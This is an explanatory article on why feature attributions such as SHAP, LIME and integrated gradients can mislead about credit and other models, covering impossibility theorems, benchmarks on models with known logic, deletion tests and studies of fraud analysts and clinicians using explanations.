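An attribution of zero doesn't establish that a feature has no effect, either. If model B's score at £50,000 were 50 instead of 70, income would get an attribution of zero, although the score would still change with every small change in the applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

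"No better than guessing" describes what an attribution can guarantee across the whole class of models, so an attribution need not mislead any particular lender half the time. For one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time on average. When they tried SHAP and integrated gradients on neural networks trained on ordinary datasets, both methods usually did little better than chance.

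The theorem doesn't apply if a lender trains its models under a rule that the score may never fall as income rises. Model B is then impossible, and a raise can't lower the score. But the employee knows this from the training rule and doesn't need an attribution.

The plain gradient is better than SHAP at showing whether the score responds to very small changes in an applicant's inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show this, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the applicant. SHAP and integrated gradients also depend on the model's behaviour near the reference, which may be far from the applicant.

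### Asking the model directly

The employee could answer the question about a £3,000 raise with one query, by changing the income to £33,000 and reading the new score. The constructive side of Bilodeau and colleagues' result is that repeated queries can answer a question once it is stated exactly.

The proof covers whether the score responds at all to changes within a given range. It assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change, so a response of a certain size must spread over some width, and random queries will eventually land on it. The test never gives a false positive, and its chance of missing a response shrinks with every query. For ten features that vary together by up to 5%, the paper calculates that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time. That is about a tenth of what TrustyAI's library needs for one SHAP explanation with its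 default sample count and 100 background rows. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits questions about only a few of them.

Decision trees break the assumption because their scores jump. An employee who can read the trees has a simple alternative for a single feature such as income. The score can change only at incomes where some tree splits, so testing one income between each pair of neighbouring splits covers every case.

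Attributions and queries differ partly in the information they give. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes informativeness from faithfulness, and notes that an explanation can match the model perfectly yet add nothing to what the prediction already revealed. "Income: −20" does add information, because it gives the gap between two scores, but it doesn't show whether a raise would help.

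### Features that could not have changed the score

Another group of proofs uses definitions from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of features sufficient if holding them at the applicant's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set resembles an anchor with 100% precision over every possible input. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

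Huang and Marques-Silva searched through yes-or-no functions of three and four features and found cases where an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value and cases where a relevant feature has a value of zero. In some cases, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one.

The same group later published a smaller example, in which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a model with only two features and three possible outputs. Converted to loan scores, it could describe a lender that gives every existing customer 60 points and looks at the payment record only for new customers:

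| | Missed a payment | No missed payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| New customer | 30 | 70 |
| Existing customer | 60 | 60 |

An existing customer who has never missed a payment scores 60. Being an existing customer guarantees that score, so customer status is relevant. The payment record is irrelevant, because the customer would score 60 even with a missed payment.

For the Shapley values, suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the background data, so the average score is 55.

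- If the explainer adds customer status first, the expected score rises from 55 to 60. Adding the payment record then changes nothing. Status gets +5 and the record gets 0.
- If it adds the payment record first, the expected score rises from 55 to 65. Adding customer status then lowers it to 60. The record gets +10 and status gets −5.

The averages are 0 for customer status and +5 for the payment record. They would mislead a reader about this customer, because it is closer to the truth that being an existing customer made the difference and the clean record did not.

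Comparing the customer with each kind of applicant separately shows where these numbers come from. The record's five points come entirely from the quarter of the background data who are new customers with a missed payment. Compared with one of them, the record gets 20 points and status gets 10. Compared with a new customer with a clean record, the record gets nothing and status gets −10. Status averages zero only because the background data contain equal numbers of these two kinds of new customer. Changing that balance would remove the zero, but the wrong ranking is harder to remove, because the payment record stays on top unless new customers with clean records outnumber those with missed payments by at least three to one.

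Not all of the group's examples are this bad. In one of the three-feature functions, the irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 1/8, while the relevant ones have −1/4 and −3/8, so a reader ranking them by absolute value would put the irrelevant feature last. The proofs establish that such models exist, but not how often real credit models behave this way. However, in the loan example one feature decides whether another counts, and a decision tree creates that structure at every split. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes continuous models with the same fault, so continuity does not prevent it.

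Whether the payment record's nonzero value is a fault depends on the question. Shapley's rule guarantees a value of zero only for a feature that the model never uses, and this model does use the payment record for new customers. The Shapley values describe how the customer differs from the background applicants, some of whom lost points for missed payments. An employee who wants to know what determined this customer's score needs the logical answer, which the Shapley values don't provide.

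The logical definition also depends on what counts as the same output. So far that has meant a score of exactly 60. If the employee cares only about approval, and the cut-off is 60, a clean payment record guarantees approval for new and existing customers alike, so the payment record becomes relevant too. Because an input can be irrelevant to the score but relevant to the decision, a letter telling an applicant that an input was irrelevant should specify which of the two is meant.

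### Changing what Shapley's rule divides

Létoffé and colleagues argue that Shapley's rule itself is sound and that SHAP applies it to the wrong quantity. SHAP divides up the model's expected output. They propose dividing up a guarantee instead:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise

With this definition, a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the loan example, fixing customer status guarantees the score but fixing the payment record doesn't, so status gets 1 and the record gets 0. If the employee asks about approval instead, fixing either feature alone guarantees the result, so each gets one half.

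The revised values add up to 1 and are never negative. They show each feature's share of responsibility for the result, but an applicant cannot learn from them how many points a feature added or whether it helped or hurt.

The revised Shapley values can also be harder to compute. Fast algorithms exist for computing ordinary Shapley values on certain kinds of logical circuit, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the revised values on these circuits is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the circuits grow. Their 2026 paper describes a program, nuSHAP, that estimates the values by sampling. For complex models, which most need an explainer, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. This check can show that the sample contains no exception, but it can't provide the logical certainty that motivated the new definition.

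They also tried a change that takes less computation. It keeps ordinary SHAP but replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output for the applicant and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees already known to cause trouble, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times over 112 inputs. The modified version never did, though they acknowledge that it offers no general guarantee.

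The practical effect of the revised definition would vary widely. The 2026 paper compares the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data and 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues describe these results as showing essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises but fair for the digits.

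### Building an attribution from simpler models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that the usual conditions leave only one possible attribution for a linear model, and proved something similar for smooth models. If a method meets those conditions and small changes to the model change its attributions only slightly, those attributions must be close to the gradient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the baseline. The more sharply the model curves, the larger the gap can be. Methods that meet the conditions therefore agree closely on a nearly linear model, whether or not they suit the question.

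Their alternative keeps only the condition that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, and starts from the simplest model they can think of. This model returns 1 if the applicant falls inside a box, such as an income between £20,000 and £40,000 and debts between £5,000 and £10,000, and 0 otherwise. They decide what the attribution should be for that model:

1. A feature gets credit if its value lies within its side of the box.
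2. The credit is larger if the other side of the box is wide. When almost any level of debt would qualify, the income condition does most of the work.
3. A large number of small boxes, each with its own weight, can approximate any continuous model.
4. The attribution for the whole model is the weighted sum of the attributions for the boxes.

With two features, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps the applicant's value and the other varies evenly over its range. Other choices in the first two steps give other known methods, so the framework shows what each method assumes about the simplest case.

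Averaging doesn't show which assumption is right. It gives the existing customer 60 for customer status and 65 for the payment record, so the payment record still scores higher even though it is irrelevant. It gives 50 for both income models, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a raise would help. Without completeness, the method falls outside the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, but this version still doesn't help answer their question.

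### Correlated features in retrained models

All of these results concern one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider the many models that a lender could have obtained by training again with a different random seed. They ask for a ranking of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across applicants, and would like it to be:

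- faithful, so that it puts income above debt-to-income ratio whenever the model relies more on income;
- stable, so that it is the same for every model the training could have produced;
- complete, so that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

Completeness here has nothing to do with attributions adding up. (The paper also summarises Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, because SHAP has both.)

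The theorem assumes that training can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. Researchers call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. A stable ranking must then also put income first for the model that relies more on the debt ratio, but a faithful ranking of that model must put the debt ratio first. A ranking therefore cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

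A computer has checked the proof. It uses no other assumption, so whether the theorem applies to a lender's model depends on whether the model's features have the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues show that two correlated features have this property if swapping them leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and the training procedure favours neither. Two training runs will then disagree half the time about which feature ranks higher.

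Correlation between two features is not enough to make their ranking unstable. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with a correlation of 0.7, the order flipped in about half of comparisons when both features had the same true effect, and never when the effects differed by 0.2. For a correlation of 0.9, the paper is inconsistent, with one table reporting flips in 48% of comparisons and another reporting none for the same difference in effects. It is therefore unclear how much the effects of two strongly correlated features must differ before their ranking is stable. Unstable rankings do seem common, since Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets.

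In the refused applicant's case, the theorem still allows a faithful ranking for the March model. The employee is explaining only that model, so the ranking doesn't need to fit models the lender never used. But the theorem does rule out reading the order as a fact about borrowers. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose refusal letter cites insufficient income under one seed and an excessive debt-to-income ratio under another, with the same data and method.

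They propose training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's importance across them and reporting a tie where the models disagree. They found that this reduced flips to below 1%. They recommend the same method for refusal letters, so the lender would name income and the debt ratio jointly. The letter would be stable, but it could give the wrong reason for the decision. If the March model relied almost entirely on the debt ratio, the letter would still cite income because other models used it. Averaging is better suited to a regulator's question about which features matter in general.

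### The case for models that need no explainer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), arguing that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that it is wrong. For decisions about credit, bail or medical treatment, Rudin prefers a model simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules or a points table.

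Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, simple models are often almost as accurate as complex ones, contrary to the usual objection. The main example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Rashomon effect supports the argument, because if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. A lender may therefore find a readable alternative among these models, even though having so many good models makes importance rankings unstable.

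Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender could follow the milder rule with little effort, and the comparison would show whether its complex model is accurate enough to justify the work of explaining it.

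A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true even though it leaves out most of what the model does. For example, "With a stable income, this application would have scored 60" is true if the employee has run that query on the March model and got that score. The claim that explanations must be wrong therefore applies to methods like LIME, which imitate the model with a simpler one, but not to counterfactuals.

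The claim about accuracy is also a finding about particular datasets, and it is weakest for images and text, where individual inputs mean little by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that a patient is better off with a well-tested opaque model than with a less accurate readable one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. The argument carries less weight for a refused loan applicant, because a good overall record doesn't settle the applicant's complaint.

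Some of these theorems also apply to readable models. Lasso, a standard way to produce a short linear formula, sets many of the coefficients to zero. According to Caraker and colleagues, it keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, which makes it the most extreme case in their comparison of model types. Such a formula is easy to explain faithfully, since anyone can see that it uses income and ignores the debt ratio, but another training run might have produced a formula that does the opposite.

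Being able to read a model doesn't settle how to divide the credit between its features, either. The lender's model is only a table of four scores for customer status and payment record, and it still produced a misleading attribution. The employee can do without an attribution, though, because the table shows that existing customers score 60 whatever their payment record, and the employee can tell the customer that.

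## Tests on models whose logic is known

The proofs show that an attribution can mislead, but not how often explainers go wrong on models like the lender's. Nobody can directly check an explanation of a deployed model, because the right answer isn't known. Researchers therefore build or train a model so that they know which features it uses, run an explainer on it, and see whether the explanation matches.

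### How the tests work

A researcher can get such a model in several ways:

- Write it by hand, like the loan formula with its two conditions. The researcher then knows everything the model computes.
- Train it on data with a planted pattern, and check that its predictions follow the pattern.
- Train a readable model, such as a short list of rules, and let the explainer treat it as a black box.

The most direct way to test whether an explainer is faithful is to run it on a model whose logic is known. Other tests are less direct because two explainers may agree by making the same mistake, and an explanation may convince an expert without matching the model.

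The results may not carry over to ordinary deployed models. Test models tend to have a few features that vary independently, whereas a credit model may have dozens of correlated ones. If a test model was trained on data with a planted pattern, it may also have learned a different pattern instead, and the researcher will then mark a faithful explanation as wrong.

The right attribution depends on the reference as well as the model, so knowing the model isn't enough to determine it. In credit data, features such as age, tenure and account balance are often highly correlated. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two ways of filling in absent features can then produce contradictory explanations, so a benchmark's designer has to choose which one to treat as correct.

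### Early tests on image models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that works even when the correct explanation is unknown. Training sets a neural network's weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases what the network learned. If the explanation hardly changes afterwards, it can't have described what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the explanations, which highlight the pixels that mattered. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture throughout. With integrated gradients, the signed attributions no longer correlated with the originals after several layers had been randomised,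 but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so someone who looked only at the pictures could have missed the change.

Another test shuffled the training labels so that the network could only memorise its images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like those from the methods that failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Its tests used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Researchers still run the original check routinely, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it proves little, since an explainer that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass. It is also a weak test of KernelSHAP and LIME, the black-box methods a lender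 is likely to use, because they work from the model's scores, which change when the weights do. The check is more useful for white-box methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that one of them, DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, does respond to random weights.

#### Planted cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation would reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant if nobody knew what to look for. This is closer to the problem an auditor faces. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue only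 if adding it to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they also trained normal networks that ignored the cues.

The table shows the results for integrated gradients on hand X-rays with the hospital tag. A similarity of 1 means two explanations are identical.

| Image | What the researchers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---:|
| With the tag | The explanation for the network that uses the tag, and an ideal one that highlights only the tag | 0.67 |
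| With the tag | The explanation for the normal network, and the same ideal | 0.46 |
| Without the tag | The explanations for the two networks | 0.35 |

Integrated gradients highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but also partly highlighted it for a network that didn't use it. An auditor could therefore have wrongly concluded that a sound model relied on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that, for images without the tag, the explanations didn't reveal the problem. A similarity of 0.35 means the two networks' explanations differed a good deal, but an auditor who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison. No method reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure detection and argues that some explainers may reveal unknown cues.

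In tabular data, unlike in images, every applicant has a value for every feature, so a full list of attributions always includes a hidden cue, though its attribution can be tiny. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 30 points for anyone who applied through a particular broker, and 2% of the background applicants used that broker. SHAP gives the broker feature −29.4 for an applicant who used the broker and +0.6 for everyone else. An auditor would probably notice the problem only after replaying a request from one of the broker's customers.

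### Benchmarks for tabular models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. One adds up weighted features. In another, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numeric one, as when salary counts differently for older and younger borrowers. In a third, one feature cancels another. In their example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has taken a drug that reduces fever. The table shows each method's average squared error, so lower is better.

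| Method | Weighted sum | Changed weights | Cancellation | All conditions must hold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |

Every method explained the weighted sum correctly, but most made errors when features affected one another. Some of these errors probably reflect different definitions of the right answer, because Lee and colleagues calculated theirs by resetting features to a baseline, usually zero, whereas Shapley's rule divides a joint effect between the features.

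That can't explain the gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, because both estimate the same quantity. KernelSHAP's error was more than eight times as large as that of sampling for cancellation and 35 times as large when all conditions had to hold, so most of KernelSHAP's error must come from poor estimation.

They also trained ordinary networks to do the same tasks. KernelSHAP did about as badly on these, but integrated gradients' error on cancellation fell from 0.175 to 0.060. In the hand-built network, cancelling features drive the gradient to zero, so the method attributes nothing to either. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient does not vanish. A weakness that appears in a hand-built model may therefore be milder in a deployed one.

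The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. Its version of DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, gave large attributions to features that could not affect the prediction, with an error of 62.9. A lender using the library's default would have had no sign of the error. When the team applied the method as its inventors had described, the error fell to zero.

#### Truth about the data and truth about the model

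In *AGOP-IxG*, written at the credit company Credit Karma, Katakam (2026) trained neural networks on three artificial datasets. Each had 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. The table shows the correlation between each method's feature ranking and the true ranking for a single case, then the share of attribution given to irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
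|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |

An explainer that spread attribution evenly across all 20 features would give 75% of it to irrelevant features in the first two datasets and 70% in the third. LIME did only slightly better than this on the harder datasets.

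These figures may make the explainers look worse than they are, because Katakam scored them against the formula that generated the data. Random noise had changed some of the training labels, yet the networks for the harder datasets still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels. A network may well have used the irrelevant features to memorise the changed labels, and SHAP would then be correct to attribute some importance to those features. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, discards the weaker and less consistent patterns in the gradients, so it may lead partly because it describes the data better than it describes the network.

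Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoided this problem by measuring the trained network itself. Their tabular network had three inputs, and they recorded how much its output changed when they lowered one input by a hundredth of its range. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

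The gradient was almost certain to score highest, because by definition it measures the effect of a tiny change. KernelSHAP instead compared each case with an input of all zeros. Three features have only eight combinations, so its 25 samples probably came close to the exact Shapley values, and its low score mostly reflects this difference in what the two methods measure. The scale is also lenient. Under the formula that the network learned to imitate, an explainer that gave each feature a third of the credit would score about 0.76 for a case with three equal inputs, well above KernelSHAP's average.

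Other benchmarks need the same comparison with guessing. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 0.62 to 0.86 for LIME and SHAP on three artificial datasets, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for random attributions. On the hardest dataset, the margins of error for SHAP's 0.62 and the random score of 0.56 overlapped.

#### Readable models trained on real data

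In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. This type of readable model adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features. They compared the model's exact overall importances with those from explainers that treated it as a black box.

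KernelSHAP put roughly 86% of feature pairs in the right order with 25 samples and 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% regardless of the number of samples and found about six of the ten most important features. These figures are averages over many people, which hide errors that cancel out, so explanations of single predictions could well be worse.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested explanations of single predictions by rule-based credit models, using the explanations to predict what the model would do for other people. LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of 20% on home-equity credit data, 16% on German Credit and 3% on a third loan dataset. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had no false positives. The test is demanding for LIME, which is designed only to describe the model near one case, but a loan officer could easily read "low debt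 was the main reason" as a rule and apply it to the next applicant.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

For a deployed model, testers commonly use a deletion test instead. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest, often with averages or zeros, and measure how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change more than it does when they replace randomly chosen features.

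The replacement values cause the main difficulty, because deleting a feature can affect two models differently even when they score every real applicant the same. Of the lender's 100 past applicants, 80 had a stable income, so deleting that feature replaces it with the average, 0.8, a value no real applicant can have. The loan formula then gives the refused applicant 56 points, a rise of 16. A decision tree that matches the formula on all four kinds of applicant, but treats any value above 0.5 as a stable income, gives 60 points, a rise of 20.

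Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on images with as many pixels replaced reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike any the first network had seen, rather than from the loss of information.

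A deletion test can reward a bad explanation, as one experiment on artificial data showed. Only four of the 16 features were useful, and the researchers ranked those four last. When they deleted features from the top of this ranking without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy held steady until they reached the useful features.

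Their remedy, remove and retrain, tests a new model each time. It shows whether a feature carries useful information, but a lender's applicant wants to know whether the March model used it. If two features carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing, even if the March model relied entirely on the deleted one. The test may also fail to distinguish between the methods. When Katakam applied it to census and credit card data, the scores of all five methods were within 0.01 of one another on each dataset.

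Researchers have proposed several replacements for remove and retrain. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes one called ROAD, which fills in the deleted parts more carefully instead of retraining. Its designers had found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the correct class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAD and remove and retrain favour blurry explanations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds a trade-off for images, where replacement values that remove more information also make the input less familiar to the model.

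Deletion scores for tabular models are hard to interpret for similar reasons:

- *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that an explainer and a deletion test may alter the inputs in similar ways, which can raise the score. An explainer could then do well by sharing the test's mistakes.
- In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the score for an XGBoost model stayed at about 0.62 whether the test removed three features or 82. It was nearly the same for SHAP and LIME, so it gave no reason to prefer either.
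- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a faithfulness score on which random attributions get about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 on house prices but 0.29 on wine quality, and LIME 0.71 and 0.31. A lender can't assume that a score from someone else's data applies to its own.

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested several faithfulness measures on perfect explanations of decision trees and found that even the best measure was 30% off the correct score. They concluded that such measures were not reliable enough for real use. A lender would learn more by building a practice model from its own applications and a formula it has chosen, then checking whether its explainer recovers the formula.

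### Which faults explanations reveal

Explainers do best when one feature almost entirely determines the model's output. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. On backgrounds without animals, the network could tell the two apart with 97% accuracy. All the explanation methods they tried, including LIME and KernelSHAP, gave weight to the background.

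The nearest equivalent in tabular data is a feature that reveals the outcome. In the heart-attack data, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that two such features, a diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, accounted for much of the models' apparent accuracy. Removing them lowered a standard accuracy measure from about 0.89 to 0.84 for all ten models. The team did not use an explainer to find this, but an analyst who saw a chest scan near the top of a SHAP chart would have good reason to investigate.

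An auditor who suspects the broker feature can also check it fairly easily by querying the model directly, which avoids the kind of false alarm that attributions produced about the hospital tag.

There is less evidence on data-processing errors. Adebayo and colleagues list mismatched preprocessing among the faults an explainer might reveal, but they tested only a related fault, in which a network receives a kind of image it wasn't trained on. The explanations often looked much like those from a network trained on such images, although for most methods the pixel rankings were almost unrelated. Similarly, in Patel's test with age bands, the SHAP values shifted but the predicted class usually stayed the same. In both cases, the researchers could see the change because they had a sound explanation to compare with. A lender could store a few test applications with their explanations and rerun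 the applications after every software update.

Errors in the training labels are harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels. They then compared two explanations of the same training image, one from a network that had learned the right label and one from a network that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every explanation method. If the lender's staff had recorded some repaid loans as defaults, an employee reading explanations would probably not notice the error.

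Explanations may also be less reliable for wrong predictions, which applicants are more likely to dispute than correct ones. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, faithfulness tended to be lower for cases the models got wrong, especially with LIME. That result comes from a deletion-style measure and shares its weaknesses.

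## Experiments with people who use the explanations

Even an explanation that describes the model correctly may not help the person who reads it. A loan officer could ignore it, misread it, or become more confident in a wrong decision. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task such as spotting fraud or diagnosing a patient, and compare how well they do with and without explanations.

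To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without the explanation. Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to detect the risk of low blood oxygen from surgical records, with and without a model that showed SHAP explanations. The doctors did better with the model. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that no one saw the predictions alone, so the gain may have come entirely from the predictions.

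### Fraud analysts with real purchases

Two experiments closely resembled a lender's daily work. Both used professional fraud analysts and real purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three analysts 200 purchases with only the transaction details, 200 with the model's score as well, and 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three explainers. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it.

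Adding the score reduced the analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51%, about as good as tossing a coin, since half the purchases were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the difference from the score alone was not statistically significant, even though the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the experiment again with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen before. They made five main changes:

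- Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they normally can.
- Two conditions used placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- Each condition had 500 purchases.

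| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Average time, second study |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
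| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Details, score and random features | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

The revenue column shows the loss as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value, because it brings surcharges and attracts more fraud, and a wrongly declined purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, which they valued at three times the sale.

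Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table, without catching any fraud. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, although the differences in revenue between showing an explanation and showing only the score were not significant.

The score saved the analysts an average of 28 seconds per purchase, partly because they escalated 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%. The average times appear to include ten minutes for each escalation, in which case fewer escalations account for about 22 of those seconds. Adding explanations to the score took the analysts 6 to 16 seconds longer and didn't significantly improve any measure of correctness. The analysts were more confident with the real explanations, saying they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions,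 compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the placebos as poor information, but their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the real explanations.

The two studies' findings about explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the first study's gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that it wasn't. The findings differ more clearly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second. A likely reason is that the analysts expected most customers to be honest and approved most purchases, which works well when 15% of purchases are fraudulent but badly when half are.

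The second study still can't rule out a real benefit or harm. Each condition included about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations, and even this difference was not significant. The analysts also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explains that randomising cases rather than people relies on each decision being independent, but seeing a model's advice on one case can change how someone decides the next.

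### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is wrong. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, about half of whom were randomly assigned to see explanations. Everyone read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two patients without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a biased model.

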